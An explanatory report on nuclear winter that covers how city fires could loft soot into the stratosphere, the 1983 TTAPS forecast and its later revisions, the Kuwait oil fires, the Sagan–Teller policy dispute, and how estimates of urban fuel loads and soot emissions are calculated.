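# Nuclear Winter: Its Physics, the Dispute over Its Size, and Its Place among Threats to Civilization

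## What is nuclear winter, and what would make it an extinction threat?

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling and darkening of the whole planet, lasting years, that could follow a nuclear war. Nuclear explosions over cities would start very large fires, and soot from those fires (the dark, light-absorbing part of the smoke) could rise above the weather, spread around the globe and block some of the sunlight. Crops could then fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Nobody has ever observed a nuclear winter, so scientists study it with computer models and partial analogues such as wildfires, volcanic eruptions and the city fires of the Second World War. They have disagreed about its size since the first forecasts in the early 1980s.

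Nuclear winter is only one of the effects a nuclear war would have. As the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains, a nuclear weapon releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat can burn people and ignite materials kilometres away, and the shock wave wrecks buildings. An explosion at or near the ground also pulverises what lies beneath it and lifts the debris into the mushroom cloud. Highly radioactive dust, called local fallout, then falls from the cloud within about a day. Blast, burns and local fallout kill mainly in and around the places the weapons hit, or downwind of them.

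Fallout has both local and widespread effects. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) counted local fallout among the direct effects of the explosions and dispersed radioactivity among the widespread ones. SCOPE, an international scientific committee that studied the subject in the mid-1980s, estimated that all the radioactivity from explosions well above the surface, and about half of that from surface explosions, would rise high into the atmosphere on very small particles and come down across the globe. By then it would be more dilute and partly decayed. Fallout is a separate hazard from the cold.

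Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who co-wrote the best-known 1983 forecast, roughly compared the death tolls from these effects in the abstract for an October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could together kill up to ten times as many as the explosions. These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a scientist long associated with the severe forecasts, and the largest combines hunger caused by cold with hunger caused by the failure of trade and government. If it is even roughly right, most of the dead would be people the explosions had not reached.

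### From explosion to famine

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites whatever will burn within its reach, except where terrain or buildings cast a shadow. The shock wave that follows can blow out flames, but it also starts new fires and leaves smouldering rubble that may flare up later. The National Academies regard this interaction between blast and fire as poorly understood. Where there is enough fuel and the weather allows, separate fires merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises over the burning area and draws in strong winds from all sides. Because these winds blow inward, a firestorm hardly spreads, but it burns nearly all the fuel inside its edge.

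The rising column carries the smoke for minutes to hours, until the air in it is no lighter than the air around it. Water vapour condenses on the way up. The condensation releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher, but it also produces rain, which can wash some of the smoke straight back down. How much soot is left in the air after the climb is one of the main points in dispute.

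Soot that gets high enough can keep rising without heat from the fire. Sunlight heats the dark particles, they warm the air around them, and the warm air rises. Researchers call this self-lofting and have observed it in wildfire smoke. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, according to studies that the National Academies cite.

High in the atmosphere, the soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the surface. Land cools quickly. The oceans cool more slowly but may stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. Rainfall patterns begin to shift within 10 to 14 days. Smoke and nitrogen oxides from the explosions also destroy ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Crops would get less light, less warmth and in many places less rain, all at once, and farmers would have no time to adapt. Whether poor harvests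 led to mass starvation would depend on food stores, trade, and what governments and ordinary people did.

Each of these links adds its own uncertainty. As a simplified example, suppose an estimate multiplies four quantities, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors pointed the same way, the result would be off by a factor of sixteen. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled, it would still typically be off by a factor of about four. The real chain is not a simple product (once smoke is thick enough, for instance, more of it adds little extra darkness), but the National Academies also conclude that total uncertainty grows at every step. They find it relatively greater for the behaviour and emissions of city fires, near the start of the chain, and for human behaviour, at the end. Their committee ran no models of its own and attached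 no climate forecast to any war scenario.

### Why the height of the smoke matters

The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, reaches up to about 7 km at the poles and 16 to 20 km at the equator. Air in it generally gets colder with height, so warm air can keep rising through it, and nearly all weather takes place there. Above it lies the stratosphere, which extends to about 50 km. There the temperature increases with height because ozone absorbs sunlight and heats the air. Warm air on top of cold air is stable, so the stratosphere hardly mixes vertically and almost no rain forms in it.

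Smoke particles that take up water last about a week in the troposphere before rain or contact with the ground removes them. In the stratosphere, particles leave mainly by settling slowly, and the National Academies put the typical lifetime of those from volcanic eruptions at one to several years. The same mass of smoke therefore dims sunlight for at least fifty times as long if it reaches the stratosphere. Soot may last even longer, because sunlight heats it and makes it rise, which counteracts settling.

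The smoke's lifetime also determines how far it travels. Winds take up to a month to mix air through the troposphere, so rain removes most low smoke before it can spread evenly. The stratosphere's slow circulation takes roughly three years to turn over, about as long as particles survive there, so smoke from one region can reach much of the planet. In simulations from 2020 that the National Academies review, weaker fires whose plumes stopped at 2 to 4 km had a negligible effect on climate, and the effect grew as hotter fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere. A war could therefore burn many cities without causing nuclear winter if the smoke stayed low.

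### Counting soot

Researchers measure soot in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million tonnes, the mass of a cube of water 100 metres on each side. The key input to a climate model of nuclear winter is the soot injection, the mass of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere in a given scenario.

Many studies assume 5 Tg of soot for a war in which India and Pakistan are each struck by fifty weapons of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires of a comparable war and got only about 0.2 Tg above 12 km, according to the National Academies. For a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, modellers often use 150 Tg.

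Spread evenly over the Earth, 5 Tg of soot comes to about 10 milligrams per square metre, less than the weight of a grain of rice, and 150 Tg to about 0.3 grams. Such small amounts matter because fine black particles absorb light very efficiently for their mass.

Older figures often count all the smoke, not just the soot. The best-known 1983 forecast assumed 225 Tg of smoke, of which 30 percent, or about 68 Tg, was soot. The rest was mostly organic carbon, which absorbs much less light. A modern estimate of 150 Tg of soot is therefore more than double the 1983 amount, although it looks a third smaller when compared with the 225 Tg of smoke.

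### Today's arsenals

Governments keep the size of their arsenals secret to varying degrees, so the public numbers are estimates. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running count, puts the world total at roughly 12,200 warheads at the beginning of 2026. Russia had about 5,400 and the United States about 5,000, together some 86 percent. China had about 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

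Not all of these warheads are ready for use. About 9,700 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,000 are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and about 2,100 of those are on high alert. The total has fallen from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986, but it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The military stockpiles have started to grow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts them about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier, partly because of a revised estimate for Russia.

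No treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since February 2026, when New START expired. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads each, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly noted that binding limits on strategic arsenals were absent for the first time since 1972, according to nuclear-news' *'Nuclear weapons do not make us safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. That same month, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

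The number of warheads sets only an upper limit on nuclear winter, because the soot comes from whatever burns. A warhead that explodes over a missile silo in open country produces far less soot than one over a dense city. The National Academies think a country would more likely use around half of its arsenal than all of it, and they propose figures of 2,000 warheads for a large exchange between major powers and 150 for a small one between regional powers. The large exchange would use about a fifth of the world's military stockpiles, and India and Pakistan together hold more than twice the number needed for the small one.

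### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Three outcomes need separate names. A global catastrophe is the death of a large share of humanity. Collapse is the loss of organised industrial society, with its power grids, long-distance trade and working governments. Extinction is the death of every human being. Writers on nuclear war often blur the last two by using "the end of civilization" and "the end of humanity" interchangeably.

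A catastrophe need not bring collapse, since famine could kill a billion people while many states went on functioning. Conversely, collapse might begin with a fairly small war. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argues that even a "limited" exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far beyond the blast zones, because these systems depend on one another and their builders favoured efficiency over resilience. That argument could hold even if the climate effect turned out to be small.

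Nuclear winter could kill billions of people and still fall far short of causing extinction. If 99 percent of the world's just over eight billion people died, more than 80 million would remain, about as many as live in Germany. If 99.99 percent died, more than 800,000 would remain. CISAC's abstract of Toon's lecture gives a range of possible deaths from none to the whole population of the Earth. The top of that range needs its own argument, because evidence for several billion deaths doesn't show that everyone would die.

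Nuclear winter is a possible extinction threat because of its reach. Explosions and local fallout would leave most of the world's land untouched, and people there would survive them, but cold and darkness could reach every continent and outlast stored food. For everyone to die, though, food production would have to fail for years even in the mildest places, and every surviving group would have to run out of ways to feed itself. Some people fish, some live on remote islands, and some could grow food under cover or in the warmest remaining regions.

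Nuclear winter is a technogenic threat, meaning one that human technology causes, although only its trigger is technological and the rest of the chain is ordinary fire, weather and hunger. Asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions can also darken the sky, causing what scientists call impact winter and volcanic winter, but those events are natural. Craters and ash layers record how often they have happened. The odds of a nuclear war are harder to estimate because it would come from human decisions or errors, and people have used nuclear weapons in only one war.

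How severe a nuclear winter would be and whether it could end humanity are separate questions that need different kinds of evidence. Physics, fire science and agronomy can narrow the estimates of soot, cooling and lost harvests, although for now two research groups can simulate much the same regional war and differ by a factor of about 25 in the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere. Whether nuclear winter could end humanity or would only devastate it depends on where the survivors of the worst of the famine were and what they could still eat. Someone could therefore accept the most severe climate forecasts and still doubt that everyone would die.

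## Where did the idea come from, and why did the first forecasts soften?

Before 1982, scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war worried mainly about ozone and dust. A fireball is hot enough to make nitrogen in the air combine with oxygen, and if it rises into the stratosphere, the nitrogen oxides it carries there destroy ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences examined this danger in a 1975 report. The danger seemed smaller as missiles grew more accurate and the superpowers moved to less powerful warheads. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, noted that only explosions of more than about a megaton (the energy of a million tonnes of TNT) send their fireballs fully into the stratosphere.

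Dust was the other concern. *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists by Levi and Rothman, compared the dust from a war of 5,000 to 10,000 megatons with the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia. The eruption may have cooled the Northern Hemisphere by less than 1°C on average, yet snow fell in New England the following June. By analogy, the dust from a full-scale war would cool the hemisphere by about one degree.

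Smoke got much less attention. Two American reports from the mid-1960s mentioned that it might affect the climate, and meteorologists knew that smoke from a Canadian forest fire in 1950 had lowered temperatures in Washington by several degrees. Nobody estimated the effect for a war until 1982, when the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" in the Swedish journal *Ambio*. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, Crutzen had read the 1975 Academy report and worried that it dealt with dust but took too little account of smoke. He and Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest, about the area of Egypt, and suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke.

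### The 1983 forecast

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan took up the idea and published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. The group is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Turco, who coined the phrase "nuclear winter", had worked on weapons effects. The others had studied dust storms on Mars, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Parade* magazine that the team had already tested its method by calculating how much large eruptions should cool the Earth, generally a fraction of a degree, and that the results agreed well with measurements.

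TTAPS's main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the yield aimed at cities and industry. To estimate the amount of smoke, the group multiplied together the area burned, the fuel consumed per square metre, the share of that fuel that became fine smoke, and the share of that smoke left after rain from the cloud above the fire.

| | Forests | Inner cities | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
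| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Fuel turned into fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Smoke left after rain over the fire | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

These came to 210 Tg, and smouldering fires brought the total to 225 Tg. More than half came from the outer parts of cities, where TTAPS expected ordinary large fires. The inner-city firestorms contributed the least.

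The optical depth of a smoke layer is a measure of how much it dims sunlight. It equals the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by the area of light that each gram blocks. Spreading 210 Tg of smoke over the Northern Hemisphere would put about 0.8 grams above each square metre. If each gram absorbs the light falling on 2 square metres, the optical depth is about 1.6. The light that gets through falls exponentially as optical depth rises, so about 20 percent of a direct beam would get through with the sun overhead. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the light would cross twice as much smoke and about 4 percent would get through.

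TTAPS then fed the smoke and dust into a climate model of a single vertical column of air. The model calculated how sunlight, heat radiation and rising air would move energy up and down the column. It had no winds to carry heat or smoke sideways, and it assumed that smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start and that the ground was either all land or all ocean. With all land, the temperature fell by about 30°C within 20 days and was still below normal after a year. The abstract reported land temperatures of −15 to −25°C and light levels of a few percent of normal for many simulated wars of several thousand megatons.

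Levi and Rothman used a much simpler calculation to show why smoke cools the ground and why its height matters. Greenhouse gases let sunlight in but absorb heat radiation from the ground, while smoke does roughly the reverse. Without smoke, their calculation puts the ground at 303 K (30°C), which is warmer than the real average because it leaves out rising air. A thick layer of smoke above the greenhouse gases absorbs all the incoming sunlight, 340 watts per square metre, and radiates half of it back to space. The ground cools until it gives off only the remaining 170 watts, at 234 K (−39°C). If the smoke lies below the greenhouse gases, they trap much of its heat and the ground cools only to 282 K (9°C). High smoke therefore cools the ground more than low smoke, and it also lasts longer.

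One objection was that the superpowers had exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air before a 1963 treaty banned such tests, without causing any such cooling. Sagan replied that those tests took place over many years, in deserts, on coral atolls and on tundra, and set no fires.

The most surprising TTAPS scenario used only 100 megatons, in a thousand warheads aimed at city centres. It had 2 percent of the main scenario's explosive power but made 60 percent as much smoke, and it cooled the land just as sharply, though not for as long. Levi and Rothman found that this result depended heavily on its assumptions. TTAPS had doubled the fuel in city centres, doubled the share of each city that counted as centre, and more than doubled the smoke that escaped the rain. Together these changes gave nearly ten times as much smoke as the main scenario's values would have. A hundred megatons was a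 small share of the 1983 arsenals, but this would not have been a small war, since the area burned equalled a tenth of the area of about 1,000 cities, nearly every city of over 100,000 people in the developed world.

### What oceans, winds, seasons and rain changed

The TTAPS group knew that modeling the planet as all dry land would overstate the cooling. Water stores far more heat than soil, and wind carries some of that heat ashore. The group estimated that oceans would make the cooling about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts. Checking this required three-dimensional models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes around the globe and calculate the winds between them.

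Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, ran one of the first of these simulations in 1983. In their simulation, temperatures forty days after the war had dropped by 15 to more than 40°C across a region stretching from Chad to Novosibirsk, with the worst cooling in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Sagan cited the result but called the simulation very crude, and the Soviet team had much slower computers than its American counterparts. The result showed that a model with oceans could still produce severe cooling, but that the cooling would vary greatly from place to place.

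Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), published their own three-dimensional simulation in 1984. They fixed the smoke in one band of latitude and height to see how the winds responded. Normally, two loops of rising and sinking air keep the northern and southern tropics apart. In a simulated April, though not in a simulated January, the heated smoke merged the loops, which could have drawn smoke into the Southern Hemisphere. Like the other early three-dimensional studies, theirs generally gave less cooling than TTAPS's all-land column, but it raised the possibility that countries far from the war would lose sunlight too.

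Michael MacCracken and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two main US nuclear weapons design laboratories, then simulated how winds would move the smoke. They released 150 Tg of it at five points in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. In the July simulation, the land under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C, while temperatures across large parts of the globe hardly changed. After about a month, the patches had spread into nearly the even layer that TTAPS had assumed. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by only a few degrees.

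The season of the war turned out to matter as much as the winds. TTAPS had assumed year-round average sunlight and a starting temperature of about 13°C. A 20-degree drop from there takes the land well below freezing, but the same drop from a summer temperature of 25°C leaves it at 5°C. This is partly why MacCracken, in a 1985 review quoted in Burr's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), found large drops in temperature but no sign of the "extended deep freeze" that TTAPS had forecast. A winter war would cool the north by only several degrees, since there is little sunlight to lose. In spring, the land would cool nearly as much as in summer but from a lower starting temperature, so frost would be more likely.

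The effect of rain was harder to settle. Any model that let rain wash out low smoke predicted a shorter cold period. But smoke also interferes with rain, because it cools the ground and warms the air above, which stops air from rising and forming clouds. Robert Malone and colleagues simulated 170 Tg of smoke released in July at a height of 2 to 5 km. Sunlight heated the smoke, and some of it rose to between 15 and 25 km, above the rain. After three weeks, ten times as much smoke remained as in a run where the particles absorbed no light. In January, when sunlight is weaker, the ratio was three to one.

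The SCOPE study of 1985 shifted attention from freezing to agriculture. Its authors thought crops could fail at temperatures well above those in the TTAPS forecast. According to Burr, a US government panel reviewed the study's volume on agriculture in 1988 and concluded that, if anything, it understated the damage. Later SCOPE work replaced the single main scenario with a range of smoke amounts. In simulations of a July war, northern mid-latitude land cooled by about 5°C at an optical depth of 0.3, 13°C at a depth of 1 and 22°C at a depth of 3.

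### "Nuclear fall" and the 1990 reappraisal

Thompson and Schneider used these corrections to argue in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the apocalyptic version of nuclear winter had become very improbable, and that a summer war would bring something closer to autumn, or "nuclear fall". They estimated that summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes would drop by roughly 10 to 15°C on average. They still thought this much cooling could ruin harvests, which people who quoted the phrase often left out.

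Their result also depended on where they put the smoke. They mixed it evenly with the air up to 7 km, which left half of it below 2.8 km. *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, found that this was the lowest placement among the main studies. In July simulations, 25 to 40 percent of the smoke placed this way escaped the rain and stayed in the air for about a year, compared with up to 60 percent with the higher placement that SCOPE recommended.

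*Climate and Smoke*, published in *Science* in 1990, was the TTAPS group's reappraisal of its forecasts. The group now estimated average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C in the northern mid-latitudes, with local drops of up to 35°C and freezing temperatures in some regions. It said that the revisions since 1983 had largely cancelled out and had changed the predicted effects by no more than a factor of two.

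By 1990, climate models gave less cooling than the all-land column model had, but the TTAPS group's estimate of the soot had gone up. The group had cut its estimates of some fuels, such as construction timber, to between a third and half of their earlier values, but it now thought that each tonne of fuel released five to six times as much soot as it had assumed in 1983. Its new estimate was 105 Tg of soot, with a range of 20 to 290 Tg. The group later calculated that its 1983 smoke had contained 22 to 45 Tg of soot, although other accounts put the figure nearer 68 Tg. The estimated optical depth of the smoke from city fires had roughly doubled. Someone who accepted the new climate models but not the new soot estimate would have expected much less cooling than the TTAPS group did.

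### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 the retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which provided a rough test of the forecasts. That January, Sagan and others had warned that smoke from such fires might heat up in the sun, rise high into the atmosphere and disturb the Asian monsoon. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated Sagan on television, expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

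Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, of the University of Washington, flew research aircraft through the smoke that spring. It blocked 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf but had little or no effect on global climate. They explained that the fires had released fewer particles than expected and that the smoke was less black, stayed mostly below about 6 km and did not last long. Sagan conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) that little of it had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

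The failed forecast for the Kuwait oil fires counts against the forecasters, because a forecast of nuclear winter also depends on the amount, blackness and height of smoke. It is much weaker evidence about burning cities. The wells were separate flames scattered across a desert and did not merge into a firestorm. They released about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and at that rate it would take four years to reach the 5 Tg of the usual India–Pakistan scenario. Smoke must also be dense to heat up in sunlight and rise further on its own, as smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 did.

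### Sagan, Teller and the threshold

The argument about policy began before the paper was in print. The group announced its findings at a Washington conference on 31 October and 1 November 1983, and the *Science* article appeared on 23 December. Critics stressed this order, including in *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Reason's hostile account of the publicity. A companion paper by biologists added that human extinction could not be ruled out.

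Sagan argued that a war using more than a threshold of around 500 to 2,000 warheads would cause a climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, and he wanted both arsenals cut below the threshold. He also thought the threshold undermined any plan for a surprise attack. Destroying the other side's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, so a first strike might cause a nuclear winter that would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back.

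The threshold was the weakest part of Sagan's case. Smoke depends on what burns, so the same number of warheads could produce very different amounts of it. Levi and Rothman combined the uncertainties in the fires and got a range of 4 to 318 Tg of smoke for a war like the main TTAPS scenario. The later simulations also seem to show cooling that increases gradually rather than suddenly at a threshold, reaching 5, 13 and 22°C as the smoke thickened tenfold. Sagan called the threshold very rough, and he saw that planners might try to stay below it with small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding and start few fires. He disliked the idea because such warheads would be ideal for a first strike.

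Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore laboratory and a leading advocate of missile defence, became Sagan's best-known opponent. He called Sagan a "propagandizer", according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. In a *Nature* article prepared with help from Livermore staff, he made the narrower scientific objection that the uncertainties were too great for firm conclusions, but also wrote that the "possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded".

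Opinion in the 1980s was more mixed than Ross suggests when he describes the dispute as a split between university and civilian scientists on one side and weapons laboratories on the other. An internal Livermore study, finished in August 1983, found that a war of 5,300 megatons could cool continental land by up to 30°C, and the scientists there called this broadly consistent with TTAPS. One of the sharpest critics of the TTAPS paper was George Rathjens of MIT, a supporter of arms control who thought the group had published too early.

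After research on the subject revived in 2007, Alan Robock and Brian Toon renamed Sagan's point about first strikes "self-assured destruction", a play on "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because the other could always strike back. Under self-assured destruction, the attacker's own harvests would fail even without retaliation. That would happen only if the attack made enough soot, and the prospect would deter only leaders who believed in it. In a 1985 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US military, Jeremiah Gertler pointed out that a government that dismissed nuclear winter might be less restrained than one that feared it. He also thought that the theory could make NATO allies doubt that the United States would ever use nuclear weapons to defend them.

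### Did the forecasts influence leaders?

American leaders knew about the forecasts. Ronald Reagan told the British opposition leader Neil Kinnock in February 1984 that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". At a press conference a year later, he cited the Tambora eruption and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do so much. Both remarks are in Burr's collection of government documents.

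There is much less sign that they acted on it. In March 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent Congress a 17-page report that accepted that some cooling was possible, called its size unpredictable and concluded that US policy needed no change. Reagan's science adviser called the report "mostly mush". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, another report that year warned that US planners drew up attacks without considering how much smoke and dust a target would produce. Officials discussed spending $50 million on research over five years, but the agencies cut this to a few million in new money. The Pentagon began to shrink its war plans in the late 1980s, but Burr's account does not connect this with nuclear winter.

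Evidence from the Soviet side is thinner. US intelligence analysts reported in December 1984 that Soviet research mostly copied Western work and was useful to Moscow as propaganda, and they expected no change in Soviet weapons policy. They also admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought, as the extract in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* shows. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power three months after the report, said in a 2000 interview that the models made by Russian and American scientists had been a "great stimulus" to act. The American physicist Frank von Hippel told the documentary producer Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified to the same effect.

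Gorbachev is the best available witness, but he was speaking years later about a decision that also had strong economic and political causes. The timing fits his account, since the world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 and he and Reagan signed a treaty banning their ground-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987. But it would fit equally well if he already wanted to cut weapons and nuclear winter only strengthened that wish.

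## How much smoke would burning cities make?

Nobody has measured the soot that rises from a burning city, so researchers have to calculate it from what they know about how cities burn. Very large fires burned Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the Second World War, but no instrument of the time could have detected their smoke high in the atmosphere. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) estimated that, together, the fires may have put up about 5 percent as much soot as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would.

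### How a nuclear explosion sets a city on fire

The heat flash comes first, and it ignites paper, curtains, dry wood and other thin materials where enough of the heat reaches them. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, noted that the centre of a one-megaton weapon briefly reaches about 100 million degrees Celsius, four to five times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India*, put the edge of the fire zone where each square metre receives about 400,000 joules. The flash delivers that much heat within seconds, while strong midday sun takes about seven minutes.

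The shock wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines, overturning stoves, short-circuiting wiring and wrecking vehicles and machinery. It also splits buildings open, exposing timber and furnishings that the walls had shielded from the flash. Toon and colleagues think nobody could fight these fires, but the National Academies list the effect of modern firefighting among the unknowns.

Separate fires merge into a firestorm only under certain conditions. Glasstone and Dolan, whose US government handbook is the standard reference on weapons effects, derived four of them from the mass fires of the war, as Toon and colleagues report:

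- at least 40 kilograms of fuel on each square metre of ground
- at least half of the buildings on fire at the same time
- wind below 3.6 metres per second, no more than a gentle breeze
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres

In stronger wind, the fires are more likely to become a conflagration, which moves through a city along a front, as in Chicago in 1871 and San Francisco in 1906. It can burn as much fuel as a firestorm but takes longer.

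Hiroshima is the best-documented case of a city burned by a nuclear weapon. The bomb exploded at about 8:15 in the morning with a yield (explosive power) of about 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Fires were widespread within half an hour. Violent winds blew from about 11:00 to 15:00 and died down at around 17:00, by which time the fire had burned about 13 square kilometres. Toon and colleagues calculated that the burning city released more than a thousand times as much heat as the bomb had, so nearly all the energy that lifted the smoke came from fuel in the city.

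The Nagasaki bomb was stronger, at about 21 kilotons, but it destroyed a smaller area. Hills shielded parts of Nagasaki, while Hiroshima is flat and was dry when it was bombed. Toon's group still uses the Hiroshima fire as its standard for every target, which overstates the burned area for hilly cities or wet weather.

The fires in Hamburg and Dresden show how much fuel can be available to a firestorm, but not how a nuclear weapon would ignite a city, because the raids used conventional bombs. Estimates for the burned districts of Hamburg range from 120 to 470 kilograms of fuel per square metre, though the origin of some is unclear. One estimate for central Dresden, which had five-storey apartment houses, is 220 kilograms per square metre, excluding the coal that residents had stored. All of these estimates are several times the firestorm threshold.

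### Would a modern city burn the same way?

The National Academies warn that historical fires may be poor guides, because building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have changed. Modern cities may also lack enough fuel in any one place to sustain a firestorm. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that some experts thought firestorms unlikely in American or Soviet cities for this reason.

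Surveys of American cities by Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues give that view some support. A typical house and its contents held 134 kilograms of fuel for each square metre of ground the house stood on. But buildings covered less than a tenth of a residential district, so the district average was only 13 kilograms per square metre. Commercial districts averaged 24 kilograms and industrial districts 44, the only district average above the threshold.

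Small and another colleague estimated that three typical American cities held 230 to 630 kilograms of fuel per square metre within two kilometres of the centre, and 70 to 180 in the ring beyond. By these figures, a weapon could start a firestorm over a downtown area but probably not over a suburb.

The contents of concrete and masonry buildings burn even though the walls don't. The National Academies cite a survey of office buildings in Kanpur, India, that found about 19 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. Nearly all of it was wood and paper, mostly in movable contents. A ten-storey building with the same load on every floor would hold about 190 kilograms per square metre of its footprint.

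If the blast brought the building down, however, the rubble might bury much of that fuel. Toon and colleagues estimated that a 15-kiloton explosion could destroy reinforced concrete buildings across about 14 percent of the fire zone. Because fuel is usually densest there, rubble might cover 20 percent or more of the zone's fuel. They left this effect out of their calculation because they lacked better information.

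### The soot formula

Like the 1983 forecast, modern estimates of the soot from a war rest on a multiplication:

soot = number of fires × burned area × fuel load × share burned × emission factor

The burned area is the area of one fire, the fuel load is the mass of burnable material on each square metre of ground, and the emission factor is the mass of soot that each kilogram of burned fuel releases. The National Academies recommend nearly the same equation, which atmospheric chemists first developed for forest and grassland fires.

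If 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, they cover 1,300 square kilometres, or 1.3 billion square metres. With 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre (10 grams per square centimetre, in the unit most papers use), that area holds 130 Tg of fuel. If all of it burns and 2 percent becomes soot, the fires produce 2.6 Tg of soot. Doubling the fuel load doubles the soot to 5.2 Tg, but if only half of that fuel burns, the total is again 2.6 Tg. Toon's group assumes that rain above the fire removes 20 percent of the soot, which would reduce 2.6 Tg to about 2.1 Tg.

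The emission factor depends mostly on what burns. Toon and colleagues used these values for the developed world around 1980:

| Material | Share of all fuel | Part that becomes soot (range) | Share of all soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 83% | 1% (0.2–2%) | 40% |
| Petroleum products | 10% | 6% (3–10%) | 29% |
| Plastics | 4% | 8% (5–10%) | 16% |
| Asphalt roofing | 3% | 10% (6–13%) | 15% |

Wood makes up most of the fuel, but the other materials make most of the soot. On average, about 2 percent of the fuel burned becomes soot. If every material were at the low end of its range, the average would be about 0.8 percent, and at the high end about 3.5 percent, so this factor alone could change the soot estimate fourfold. Americans used about twice as much plastic per person in 1995 as in 1980, which would raise the average slightly. Soot output also depends on how a fire burns, and smouldering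 fires give off very little. The National Academies consider the emission factors highly uncertain and want new field measurements.

### How the estimates for India and Pakistan grew

Nobody has surveyed the fuel in hundreds of cities, so Toon and colleagues estimated it from population. They assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material per inhabitant, counting homes, workplaces, shops, vehicles, roofs and stored fuel. This figure came from an earlier estimate that developed countries held about 11,400 Tg of such material in 1980, when they had about 1.1 billion people. Its range was 7 to 15 tonnes per person.

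Hamburg allows a rough check of the figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per person. About 20,000 people lived on each square kilometre of the burned districts, so the fuel load there would have been 220 kilograms per square metre, well within the range of the wartime estimates.

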